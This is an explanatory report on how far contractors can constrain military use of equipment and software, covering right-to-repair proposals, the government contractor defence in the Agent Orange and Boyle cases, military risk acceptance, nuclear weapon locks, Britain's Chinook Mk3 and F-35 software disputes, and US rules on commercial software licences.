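Some officials and legislators now want the military to have a right to repair its own equipment. On 30 April 2025 Hegseth ordered the Army to include right-to-repair provisions in all new contracts and to seek them in existing ones. To illustrate the possible savings, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll cited a part that the vendor sold for $14,000. His team scanned it, worked out its design and printed a prototype in 43 days for $3,000, according to *Who Controls the Wrench*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Driscoll said the new part was also stronger. The $3,000 may not cover everything needed to certify and produce the part. The team managed without the vendor's drawings, but copying a jet engine or an encrypted radio that way would be much harder.

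The watchdog group POGO, which sides with the services, writes in *The Right to Repair for the United States Military* that contractors may withhold tools and data, or cancel a warranty if soldiers do the work themselves. A House bill from September 2025, summarised in Congress.wiki's *Warrior Right to Repair Act of 2025* (2025), would have required firms with new contracts to give the department "fair and reasonable access" to the parts, tools and information that their own repairers use.

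Contractors see a right to repair as a threat to their investment. A firm will be less willing to spend its own money on a component it hopes to sell to both airlines and the Air Force if its drawings can reach a competitor. ITIF's *Defense Right to Repair Proposals Shouldn't Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025) called the Senate's proposal for the 2026 defence act "a solution in search of a problem". The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon's “Right to Repair” Crusade* warned that an overbroad law could drive away new suppliers, including makers of drones and AI. Firms also earn money from repairs, and Jovovic's *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (2026) lists fear of losing revenue alongside fear of losing control of intellectual property. If firms now sell equipment cheaply and earn their profit on support, a right to repair could lead them to charge more at the start.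 The military might still prefer that, since it would see the full price while it could still choose another supplier.

Congress left the Senate's repair provision out of the final 2026 act, along with a House alternative under which the military would have paid for access to repair data as a service. The proposals returned in 2026 with more support. In June the House Armed Services Committee adopted Representative Pat Harrigan's amendment to secure the technical data that the military needs for repairs (Ripon Advance, *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (Robertson, 2026) reported that by late July both chambers' versions of the 2027 act endorsed a right to repair. Some scholars told Robertson that the provisions would still protect patents and trade secrets. Congress had not yet enacted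 the 2027 act on 8 December 2026, the date of the bill text cited here (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

The bills would make government purpose rights the default, which would change little for a jointly funded part like the pump. The default would matter far more if it also applied to parts that a firm had developed entirely with its own money, because the military now gets only limited rights to those.

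### When a missing drawing stops a mission

No class of data rights limits which missions the military may carry out. That includes "government purpose" rights, because the rules define a government purpose as any activity to which the US government is a party, whether a bombing raid or a relief flight.

Still, a plane that nobody can repair cannot fly either mission. The Air Force's special operations command complained to RAND, a research organisation, that it had difficulty getting timely support when certain aircraft failed in theatre. It believed better access to technical data would help. Suppose one of these aircraft breaks down at a remote base the day before a raid. The mechanics have the spare part, but only the contractor knows how to calibrate it, and its technician is two days away, so the commander has to call off the raid.

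For the commander, the result is the same as if the contractor had forbidden the raid. But the contractor may not know about the raid, and the same fault would also have stopped a medical evacuation. A calibration manual, a technician on the base or a second aircraft would have let the raid go ahead. None of these would help if the contractor's terms ruled out raids, because the contractor would object even if the plane worked.

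If such a breakdown is an emergency, the rules already let the government give the data to another repairer, even where it has only limited rights, as long as it notifies the owner as soon as practicable. This helps only if the government has the data, and in the example the contractor still holds the calibration procedure.

The evidence that missing data rights raise costs and cause delays is stronger than the evidence that they stop missions. In 2006 GAO found no systemic problem with access to technical data among maintenance units in Southwest Asia, although it had limited information. The Humvee shortage came during a war, but GAO did not estimate how many more vehicles other manufacturers could have delivered.

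Repair is harder to separate from use when a new mission requires a change to the machine. An air force that wants its planes to carry a new missile may have to alter their software, and if only the manufacturer can do that, a limit on modification also restricts what the planes can be used for. Britain met a related problem with its Chinook Mk3 helicopters. A contractor could also withhold repairs because it disapproved of a war, and its control of the drawings would then give it a veto over the use of the planes. GAO recorded no such refusal in its seven cases, and said contractors were generally reluctant to share data because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

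## Agent Orange and a helicopter hatch: the contractor warns, the government decides

A contractor with no say in how the military uses its product may still face a lawsuit when the product hurts someone. American courts addressed this problem in cases about a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam and a Marine helicopter that crashed off Virginia. The courts protect the contractor if the government approved the design and the contractor warned the government of the dangers.

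### A herbicide made for the Army

Between 1961 and 1971, American and South Vietnamese forces sprayed herbicides on forests, crops and the edges of military bases to deprive the enemy of cover and food. The most widely used was Agent Orange, named after the orange band on its drums. It was a roughly equal mixture of two weedkillers, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, which firms such as Dow and Monsanto also sold to civilians.

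Agent Orange contained 2,4,5-T at a purity of more than 90 per cent, while civilians could not buy it at concentrations above 55 per cent, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (2008). A farmer who buys weedkiller gets a label with instructions on how much to use, but in Vietnam the military decided the amount. It kept the herbicide in unlabelled barrels and often mixed different makers' batches. As the spraying increased, the government placed many of the contracts under the Defense Production Act, which helped the makers obtain scarce materials.

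Making 2,4,5-T leaves traces of dioxin, a toxic by-product, in amounts that depend on the process. Veterans later argued that the makers could have avoided most of the dioxin by using the German firm Boehringer's slower, lower-temperature process. Dow bought the details of that process in December 1964 and began using it two years later. The government had not told the makers which process to use or how much dioxin it would accept.

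Some of the makers knew that factory workers exposed to dioxin had developed chloracne, a severe skin disease, and some knew of liver damage. In March 1965 Monsanto's medical director wrote that dioxin could "very conceivably" be a potent carcinogen.

The government had meanwhile looked into the danger itself. On 26 April 1963, military officers, officials from other agencies and representatives of Dow and another maker, AmChem, met at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland to assess Agent Purple, a mixture similar to Agent Orange. They concluded that the amounts the military was spraying, and its methods, posed no health hazard to people or domestic animals. AmChem's representative mentioned skin reactions in perhaps one person in a thousand. The minutes also referred to a lack of workplace incidents, although at least two American makers had already had outbreaks of chloracne or other problems among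 their workers. A government-sponsored study that began the same year eventually led the military to stop the spraying.

Veterans began suing the makers of Agent Orange in the late 1970s. The makers settled for $180 million on the eve of trial in 1984. An appeal court later described that sum as "nuisance value" because the firms might have spent about as much on lawyers. Veterans who had stayed out of the settlement lost their cases, partly because they could not prove that Agent Orange had caused a particular illness or which firm had made the batch responsible. The settlement fund paid some 291,000 people but accepted no claims after 1994. Veterans who fell ill after that brought new lawsuits, but by then the Supreme Court had set out the makers' main defence in a case about a helicopter.

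### The hatch that opened outward

On 27 April 1983 a Marine CH-53D helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, claiming that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut, and that other equipment obstructed the handle. He also blamed Sikorsky for a faulty repair to the flight controls. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

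In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five justices out of nine recognised what lawyers call the government contractor defence. Under this rule, a contractor is not liable under state law for a defect in the design of military equipment if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment matched those specifications.
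- The contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The approval and matching requirements together ensure that a government officer considered the feature in question, so it was not merely the contractor's own idea. Without the duty to warn, contractors would have an incentive to keep quiet about dangers, since speaking up might lose them the contract and silence would keep them safe from lawsuits.

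Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, began with the law on suing the government, which lets people claim damages when federal employees are negligent, but not when the claim is about a "discretionary function", roughly a decision that calls for policy judgement. Scalia thought choosing a design for military equipment was such a decision, because officials may have to trade safety against effectiveness in combat. If juries could make contractors pay for these choices, the contractors would either refuse to build the designs or raise their prices. Through those higher prices, the government would be paying for decisions that Congress had protected from damages claims.

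Scalia gave two examples in which the defence would not normally protect the maker. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can add a safety feature that state law demands and still fulfil the contract. If an official orders helicopters from stock by model number, with hatches that happen to open outward, the government has shown no particular interest in the hatch design.

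Boyle's father wanted a stricter test, under which a contractor that had played a real part in the design would have had to tell the government about safer alternatives as well as the dangers. Scalia replied that this would discourage contractors from helping with design. The Court left open whether Sikorsky had met the three conditions. It sent the case back because the appeals court might have weighed the evidence itself, which was the jury's job.

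Justice Brennan, in a dissent that two other justices joined, doubted that the government would always have made a real decision, because its approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect. He also objected that the defence would cover a blatant and easily fixed fault if the contractor had missed it. The duty to warn is weak in such cases because a firm that doesn't look for dangers has nothing to disclose, and the threat of a lawsuit would give it a reason to look.

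Brennan and Justice Stevens argued in separate dissents that Congress should decide the matter. Contractors had campaigned for years for a law to protect them, but Congress had not passed one. The government contractor defence is therefore a weaker precedent for military control than the patent law of 1918, which Congress enacted at the Navy's request.

### What the makers had to tell the Army

The veterans' new lawsuits reached the Second Circuit as sixteen appeals, and in February 2008 the court ruled for the makers.

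The judges found the question of approval difficult. The contracts did not mention dioxin, and the makers admitted that they had been free to choose their process. Like the maker of the air conditioner, they might have been able to make a safer product and still fulfil the contracts. But the court held that the Army had approved the herbicide as it was, because it examined the herbicide's toxicity in 1963 and then kept ordering it. The court relied on an earlier case in which the Air Force had reordered a parachute cable for a fighter jet after learning that the cable's coating was prone to cuts.

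The herbicide clearly matched its specifications. Even the veterans' own expert accepted that it could contain some dioxin and still comply.

The Second Circuit doubted that the makers could prove, without a trial, that they had shared what they knew with the government or that it had known far more than they did. It still ruled for them because it read the duty to warn narrowly. A contractor must disclose only dangers "substantial enough to influence the military decision", since a list of every conceivable risk would bury the important ones. The documents showed that the makers knew about skin disease and liver damage in people who made or handled the chemicals but, in the court's view, not that they knew the spray could give soldiers cancer years later. The Monsanto memo gave no basis for its suspicion and did not deal with the trace amounts in Agent Orange, so it did not change the court's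 view. The judges expressed no view on whether the makers should have investigated further.

The full appeal court refused to rehear the case in May 2008, according to *Application of the Government Contractor Defense Affirmed in Agent Orange Cases* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2008). The Supreme Court declined to take it in 2009, according to *Thirty Years of Agent Orange Litigation* by Majkowski and Aiosa (2010), whose law firm had represented some of Agent Orange's makers.

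The Army clearly chose the herbicide, but it is harder to say that it chose to accept the risk of cancer, which participants in the Edgewood meeting do not seem to have considered. The court treated the Army's general finding of "no health hazard" as enough.

The government takes responsibility for the choice but often does not have to pay damages. Under the doctrine of *Feres v. United States* (1950), members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. If the contractor also has a defence, neither it nor the government has to pay damages. Veterans can still claim disability benefits without proving that anyone was at fault.

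### Who may accept a risk

Courts look at these decisions years afterwards. While engineers are still designing a system, the military uses its own procedure to decide which dangers it will live with. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012) sets out the method. Engineers list the hazards and grade each one by the worst harm it could cause and by how likely that harm is. They then look up the level of risk in this table:

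| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. "Remote" means the accident is unlikely but possible during the life of one item, and "improbable" generally means a chance of less than one in a million.

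An official has to accept each remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under the defence department's 2012 rules, as quoted in a presentation published by NDIA, the decision on high risks belonged to the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a service such as the Navy. A program executive officer, who typically oversees a group of related programmes, decided on serious risks, and the manager of each programme decided on medium and low ones. For high and serious risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree.

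Suppose a new helicopter has a hatch like the one on Boyle's. If the hatch jams under water, somebody may drown, so the severity is rated catastrophic. The engineers think such a death is unlikely but possible during the life of any one helicopter, so the probability is rated remote and the risk serious. A program executive officer would have to accept that risk, with the agreement of the crews' representative, before the helicopter carried anyone.

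The programme could instead fit a small explosive charge that blows the hatch out under water. If tests put the chance of a drowning below one in a million, the probability is graded improbable and the risk medium, so the programme manager can accept it. The severity remains catastrophic, because a crew member trapped by a failed charge would die. But if the programme leaves the hatch alone and several crew members drown in the first few years, engineers may have to regrade the probability as occasional. The risk is then high, and the decision goes up to the acquisition executive.

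The department wants designers to remove a hazard if they can. If they can't, they should reduce it, and their next choices, in order, are to change the design, add safety devices or add alarms. Signs, procedures and training come last, and designers should avoid relying on them alone where an accident could kill. A maximum takeoff weight printed in a flight manual belongs in this last group because it works only if the crew obeys it. The rules of an Air Force test centre, Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), put the probability of human error in safety-critical work between one in a thousand and one in ten.

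The manufacturer does much of the testing, proposes remedies and can see the hazard records, to which the government receives government purpose rights. But it does not accept the risk. At Arnold, the centre's commander accepts high risks and more junior commanders accept the others, without having to consult anyone outside the centre first. The department's method was still in force there in May 2026.

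The definition of an acceptable risk also leaves room for judgement, because it is whatever risk the responsible official is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". The standard's core requirements contain no separate procedure for war, but officials can reasonably accept more danger when the mission matters more. Suppose an air force wants to fly its transports five tonnes over the normal limit to supply a besieged town. The manufacturer's engineers can estimate how much this would raise the chance of a wing failing, and a government official can then decide that supplying the town justifies the risk. If a pilot overloads a plane without waiting for that decision, the pilot answers to a commander, not to the manufacturer. The official's approval does not reduce the chance of a wing failing, so it would be foolish to ignore the manufacturer's figures.

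### Locks that the President ordered

In 1962 the US government decided to put locks on some of its own nuclear weapons.

The United States had stationed the nuclear weapons in Europe with its own forces and those of its NATO allies. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had stopped sending more to the allies until there were plans to fit locks. American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally ill soldier might try to fire one. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records that on 6 June Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands.

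Some weapons would get an electromechanical lock that kept them from working until someone entered a numerical code. Certain bombs that were difficult to convert would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated that the programme would cost about $23 million and finish by August 1964. He thought the locks would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter soldiers from using the weapons without permission during a crisis. They could not guarantee that a weapon would stay unusable if a foreign power seized it and had time to work on it.

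The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness. Their worry resembles the Pentagon's later complaint that a contractor's restriction might block an urgent operation. Wiesner answered that commanders at any level could hold the code. If necessary, the government could release it to the American officer guarding the weapons, and the unit would be as ready to fire as it had been without the lock. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) gave the highest national priority to work on the locks, which became known as permissive action links (PALs).

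These built-in locks restricted American soldiers as well as allied ones. The government could accept them because it chose who held the code. If a private manufacturer had kept the code and released it only for wars it approved of, the same lock would have given the manufacturer a veto over the President.

### When a warning is not enough for the maker

Suppose Sikorsky had believed that its hatch made the helicopter too dangerous to fly over water. It could have warned the Navy and offered a different hatch. If the Navy had considered the warning and insisted on the original design, Sikorsky could have built it and had a good defence against later lawsuits, but it would have had no right to stop the Navy from flying the helicopter over water.

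Sikorsky could have asked for a contract term that banned flights over water, though the Navy would presumably have refused. *Boyle* doesn't make such a term unlawful, because the case concerns claims by injured people, not the agreement between buyer and seller. But the ruling weakens one argument for a veto, because a contractor protected by the defence can't easily say it will have to pay for the military's mistakes unless it controls how the military uses its product.

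That argument is stronger for a firm that sells the military the same product it sells everybody else. The Second Circuit said a seller of off-the-shelf goods cannot use the defence, since the government has not decided how they are designed. Such a firm may still be liable for defects, so it has a better reason to set safety conditions and want the buyer to obey them.

A warning is also of little use to a maker whose objection is moral. The duty to warn exists because manufacturers often know things about their products that officials don't. A Dow chemist who opposed destroying Vietnamese crops would have had nothing new to tell the Army, which was spraying the crops to destroy them, though the chemist's knowledge of dioxin could have changed the Army's mind. AI firms have since defended some of their use restrictions as safety conditions, as Amodei did with autonomous weapons.

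A maker that cannot accept the government's decision may be able to decline the contract, but the Defense Production Act allows the government to require firms to accept defence orders and fill them before their other work. The government applied the Act to many of the Agent Orange contracts.

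## Britain's Chinook Mk3 and F-35: buying aircraft without control of the software

By December 2001 Boeing had delivered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters to the British Ministry of Defence. They met the contract and in some respects exceeded it, according to *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. But the ministry could not show that the software behind the flight instruments was safe, so it put the helicopters into storage. An official needs some estimate of a risk before accepting it, and nobody could estimate the risk from this software.

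### Eight helicopters in storage

The ministry had ordered 14 Chinooks in 1995. Six were ordinary models and flew without trouble. The ministry wanted the other eight for special forces, with longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation, at a cost of £259 million. The displays for the weather radar and other systems turned out not to fit in the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the British programme couldn't afford one. The ministry settled for a cockpit unlike any other Chinook's, with a mixture of old analogue instruments and new digital ones.

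British officials need a safety case, a documented argument that an aircraft is safe, before they can clear it for normal flying. For software, engineers may have to examine the source code, the program as its programmers wrote it, because flight tests can miss faults that engineers would find in the code. For example, an altitude display might freeze whenever two sensors disagree during a steep turn. A crew might fly for months before this happens, and then be in cloud, where they can't see that the reading is wrong.

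The contract did not require anyone to analyse the Mk3's code and software documents to British standards. Officials had expected to argue that the cockpit was safe because it resembled the Dutch one, but the British cockpit turned out to be too different. The helicopters could therefore fly only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where the pilot could see well enough to fly without the flight displays. Under these restrictions, they could be used only for limited trials.

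In the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD’s Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), the committee's chair, Edward Leigh, blamed the "appalling decision" to buy the aircraft without securing access to the source code. The trade site Army Technology reported that officials had failed to ask for the code and that Boeing then refused to provide it. In 2004, however, the National Audit Office reported that one of the main avionics contractors had recently offered access to some data. It also warned that analysing the older software would be slow and expensive and might fail, because the software did not suit the methods engineers used to check it. Access to the code would have helped but might not have got the helicopters into service.

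In June 2004 the ministry chose a plan called Fix to Field, which would have made the Mk3s both airworthy and fit for special operations. It was still working on this plan in March 2007, when the army needed more helicopters in Afghanistan. The ministry then switched to Reversion, a plan to convert the Mk3s to the simpler Mk2 standard. It did not consult Boeing before deciding, and the estimated cost later rose by 70 per cent. FlightGlobal reported that the ministry expected deliveries from mid-2009 through 2010. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters*, a summary of its June 2008 report, gives the expected total cost as about £422 million, or more than £50 million a helicopter. The auditors thought that Reversion would have been unnecessary if the ministry had moved faster on Fix to Field, so the ministry's own slowness caused some of the delay.

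Meanwhile the ministry fitted night-flying equipment to some of its older Chinooks, which took nine months and cost about £70 million. The Public Accounts Committee said this made the aircraft harder to fly and questioned whether the ministry should accept the risk. The ministry kept using the equipment because it let crews attempt important missions they would otherwise have had to refuse. It was evidently willing to accept a risk when it had some idea of how large the risk was.

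The Ministry of Defence's own safety rules barred the Mk3 from flying in cloud, because the ministry had failed to buy the information it needed to satisfy them. No contractor had told the Royal Air Force which missions the helicopter could fly.

### What Britain means by operational sovereignty

While the Mk3s sat in storage, Britain was negotiating over a much larger purchase. The Joint Strike Fighter, now called the F-35, is a stealth aircraft that Lockheed Martin builds in a US-led programme. The British government had chosen it in 2001 for its future aircraft carriers and planned to buy up to 150. Ministers said they would need "operational sovereignty" over the fleet.

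The ministry defined this as control over essential aspects of the aircraft, according to The Engineer's *Sovereignty assured*. Britain had to be able to fit the F-35 into its own operating environment, to operate, maintain, repair and upgrade it, and to certify it as safe to fly. The underlying aim, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industrial Strategy* of December 2005, was to be able to "operate our equipment in the way we choose". The ministry could still buy equipment abroad if it had suitable guarantees, such as access to technology, or if it judged the extra risk to its independence acceptable.

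Later governments expressed the same idea in different words. In a ministerial statement of February 2012, the government promised to protect "freedom of action" by sustaining the necessary skills, infrastructure and intellectual property (Parallel Parliament, 2012). In a white paper that month, it linked the "essence of sovereignty" to a country's freedom to use its forces as it sees fit, according to a paper from RUSI, a British defence research institute. By 2021 the UK government was using the term "operational independence".

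Each of these phrases covers several powers, and a buyer can have one without the others. Britain needs a working aircraft and a trained pilot to send an F-35 on a raid. Officials need evidence of how the aircraft's software behaves before they can certify it. Repairs require parts, tools and technical data, much as they do for the American services that lack data rights.

The aircraft also uses mission data, a set of files describing the radars and missiles it may meet, so that its sensors can recognise them. These files are separate from the aircraft's main program. If an enemy changes its radar signals, Britain needs intelligence about the new signals and the tools to write and load a new file, but not the source code. To fit a new British missile, Britain may need the source code, or help from someone who has it.

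### The threat to withdraw

On 14 March 2006 the US Senate held a hearing on the Pentagon's decision to cancel an alternative engine for the F-35, which Rolls-Royce was developing with General Electric, according to Government Executive's *British demand better access to fighter jet program* (2006). Lord Drayson, Britain's minister for defence procurement, told the hearing that Britain must be able to operate and upgrade the aircraft "as we see fit and without recourse to others". Otherwise he would not sign the next agreement, covering production and support, and Britain would not be able to buy the aircraft. An Australian admiral made a similar demand. The Washington Times (2006) reported that without full access to the software the jets would remain under American control and could be "switched off" without warning.

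Tom Burbage, who ran the F-35 programme at Lockheed, thought the issue of technology transfer was more emotional than factual. He said Britain would not receive aircraft until 2014 and that "the USA does not release things that far in advance" (FlightGlobal, *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*).

In May, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the aircraft and so keep operational sovereignty. They also agreed to protect sensitive technologies, and their governments were still working out the details, as Warwick reported. In December, the House of Commons Defence Committee urged ministers not to sign unless they got guarantees by the end of the year. Otherwise, it wanted most of the effort and money to go into a "Plan B" with a different aircraft, according to FlightGlobal.

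Drayson signed the agreement on 12 December 2006, saying he had received "the necessary assurances from the USA". Britain had still not committed to buying any jets (DefenceTalk, 2006). According to a later DefenceTalk report, the committee welcomed the agreement but worried about how the assurance would work in practice, and the government replied that it would watch progress "very closely" before ordering.

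### No source code for any partner

In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who handled the F-35 programme's international affairs, said no partner would get the source code, and "that includes everybody". The United States would set up a facility to develop the software, incorporate changes and send new versions to everyone flying the jet. Schreiber said his government had met all its partners' requirements and given them ways to upgrade their aircraft without the code. Britain's Ministry of Defence replied that it had the data it needed "at this stage of the programme" and was confident of getting the rest.

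*US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues, 2010), a Cranfield University paper, treats this as the reopening of a dispute that Bush and Blair had settled in 2006. That may be too strong, because in public the two leaders had promised that Britain would be able to do certain things with the aircraft and had not mentioned handing over code. But if only an American facility can change the main program, Britain cannot upgrade its jets "without recourse to others".

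Britain also had reasons to limit its protests. The US Senate was about to consider a treaty that would ease defence exports to Britain. A congressional source quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) said that if Britain got the treaty and then rejected the jet over its source code, people would think Britain was endangering the special relationship.

By 2025, Britain did not expect to use its own Spear 3 missile on the F-35 until the early 2030s, partly because integrating the missile depended on delayed upgrades to the software that all F-35 users share.

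### The "kill switch"

In March 2025 the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and people in several European countries asked whether it could also disable the F-35s it had sold them. Denmark had particular reason to ask, because it flies the F-35 and President Trump wanted to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory. According to the rumour, the aircraft had a "kill switch", a hidden command that could stop them from flying or fighting. That would be about the most severe restriction a seller could build in.

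The American office that runs the F-35 programme said the jet had no kill switch, and Lockheed said it gave customers what they needed to sustain their jets. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that a remote shutdown was possible. A RUSI analysis also found "no explicit kill switch" that could stop the jet from flying "on any given day".

The word "explicit" does not rule out slower methods. If the United States ended all support for a European air force, the jets could still fly the next day. But F-35 users draw many of their spares from a common international pool, so over the following weeks mechanics would run short of some parts and start taking them from one jet to repair another. The mission data would also go out of date. Even Britain, which prepares its own files, does so at a laboratory shared with Australia and others on an American air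 base in Florida. After a few months without new data or software, pilots might face radars that their aircraft could not identify. The air force could probably fight a short campaign but could not count on fighting a long one.

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said that an F-35 could be "jailbroken" like an iPhone, meaning its owner could change the software without permission. Even if he is right, a country that changed the software this way would still need spare parts.

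### Lockheed's control and Washington's

The US government holds most of the control over foreign F-35 users. Lockheed needs export licences to share sensitive technology, and Burbage called the licensing process "cumbersome". Turkey was a partner in the programme and its firms made parts for the jet, but in 2019 the United States expelled it for buying Russian air-defence missiles and withheld the jets built for it. Lockheed would presumably have been willing to deliver them.

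Lockheed also has leverage over the aircraft's users, including the American military. In November 2019 the Pentagon and the company were disputing the rights to nine algorithms. The dispute delayed work on a simulation that the Pentagon needed before it could approve full-rate production, according to Host (2019). A foreign air force that wants technical information may therefore need Lockheed's cooperation as well as Washington's permission.

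In the Chinook case, the suppliers held the information and the ministry had not secured it in the contract. The auditors did not mention export law when they explained what went wrong.

Drayson's demand to use the F-35 "as we see fit" was close to what Hegseth later asked of Anthropic. But Drayson's main opponent was another elected government, the United States, which had refused to release the code. Michael's complaint that a private firm was overruling elected officials would therefore not have helped Drayson.

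### Software that the buyer cannot inspect

A European air force cannot easily check the denials that the F-35 has a kill switch. Flying the aircraft might not reveal one, because a hidden command might do nothing until somebody sends it. Access to the source code would help, but the F-35 had about eight million lines of it on board in 2009. The buyer would also have to confirm that the program in the jet was built from that code, and repeat this check after every update.

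There are good reasons to doubt that such a switch exists. An enemy who discovered it might be able to ground American jets too, and its exposure would ruin Lockheed's export sales. A supplier that writes the updates also needs a hidden switch less, because it can add a new restriction in the next version. The buyer can refuse that version, but only by giving up its improvements.

After the Chinook affair, the British ministry promised not to sign contracts until it had arranged access to essential source code or found another way to assure safety. It would also consider any refusal of access when choosing between bids, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009). The ministry agreed to give more weight to other countries' safety records with the same equipment, if their certifiers could show they were competent. This can sometimes let a ministry clear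 an aircraft whose code it has never seen. But a good safety record is evidence only that the software works when its maker wants it to, and doesn't show whether the maker could disable it.

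## Commercial software since 1994: the vendor's licence as the default

When the US Department of Defense buys software also sold to the public, its own rules make the seller's contract the starting point. That contract is usually a commercial licence, the standard terms on which a firm lets all its customers use its software, and it may forbid some uses. These rules are the strongest evidence against the claim that contractors never restrict the military.

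### Why Congress preferred the open market

An army that needs a spreadsheet program can pay a firm to write one to military specifications or buy one already on the market. In the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, Congress told agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade associations filed in support of Anthropic, quotes a 1994 Senate report on the Act's purpose. The aims given in that report were to "eliminate the need for research and development", shorten the wait for new equipment, and reduce detailed specifications and expensive testing.

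Those reasons concern money and time. They do not include giving vendors a say over military operations.

Under the law that grew out of the Act, an agency buying a commercial product may add only clauses that statutes or executive orders require, or that fit standard commercial practice. The matching regulation, now the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 12—Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), dates from September 1995. Even so, the number of clauses for commercial purchases in the defence supplement to that regulation has grown from three in 1996, according to the Coalition for Government Procurement (2025), an industry group.

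Software counts as commercial if it is "developed or regularly used for nongovernmental purposes" and the vendor has licensed it to the public, has offered to, or will do so in time for delivery. The military's own use of it doesn't matter, so a chatbot that banks use is commercial software even if an intelligence officer uses it to choose targets.

The vendor can also make minor modifications for the military, as long as they either leave the program's civilian function largely intact or are of a kind that vendors customarily make. Lawyers might disagree about whether retraining a chatbot to plan air strikes would still count as minor.

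Once any part of the Department of War has bought an item under the commercial rules, later buyers must generally use those rules for it too, unless the head of their purchasing organisation decides otherwise. The department's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* contains this requirement and also tells officials to look for chances to use commercial software at every stage of a purchase.

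### The rule after the 2026 rewrite

The Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* contains the current rules on software licences. Officials should acquire commercial software "under the licenses customarily provided to the public" unless those licences "are inconsistent with Federal procurement law or do not otherwise satisfy user needs". They may not require a vendor to give the government wider rights unless the vendor agrees.

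The Department of Defense's 2014 guide *Better Buying Power* describes the government's unlimited rights in software it paid to develop as "All uses; no restrictions". For commercial software, the guide refers officials to the vendor's customary licence instead.

The DFARS rewrite took effect on 1 February 2026 and made small changes to the wording. Under the earlier version, *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights*, the government "shall have only the rights specified in the license". The new text omits "only". The general federal rules have softened in a similar way. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (2002), the government "shall have only those rights" that the licence specifies, while under the rewritten regulation, *FAR Overhaul*, it "should have only those rights".

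Officials must still negotiate for any right that the customary licence does not convey, so a government lawyer who used these changes to argue that the licence is no longer the only source of the government's rights would have a weak argument. The rewrite was meant to remove text that was neither required by statute nor essential. The wording may change again, since the department plans to consult the public before making the new rules permanent, according to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*.

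### When officials can refuse a licence

A licence conflicts with procurement law if, for example, it commits the government to cover the vendor's losses without a cap. Officials would find it harder to argue that a limit on what the software may be used for conflicts with procurement law, because they would have to point to a law that prevents the government from accepting one. Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" clauses in AI contracts is not such a law.

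The exception for users' needs is wider. Suppose an Air Force planning staff wants an AI model to suggest targets for air strikes, and the vendor's usage policy forbids it. An official can conclude that the licence does not meet the staff's needs. The Air Force can then ask the vendor to drop the term, perhaps for a higher price, buy a different model, or pay a firm to write new software. But it cannot use the exception to take the first vendor's model and disregard the licence.

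Hegseth's order fits the rule if it is read as a decision that no licence meets the department's needs unless it allows every lawful use. That reading is a stretch in some cases, because the exception concerns "user needs", and an office that wants a model to summarise supply contracts does not need the right to plan strikes with it.

Officials could argue that an office may later want to do more with software it already has. Department of Defense rules already require officials to consider long-term needs when they buy commercial software. When the department proposed this requirement, several respondents objected that it would make commercial software harder to obtain and deter firms new to defence work. The department kept the requirement, along with the ban on taking wider rights without the vendor's agreement.

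### The terms that the government strikes out

Some commercial terms do not bind the government even if an official accepts them. A common example is an indemnity, a customer's promise to cover the vendor's losses if something goes wrong. Federal officials generally may not commit money that Congress has not provided, and an open-ended indemnity could cost any amount. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2013) voids such a promise, even if an official has clicked "I agree", unless a statute and the agency's own rules authorise it.

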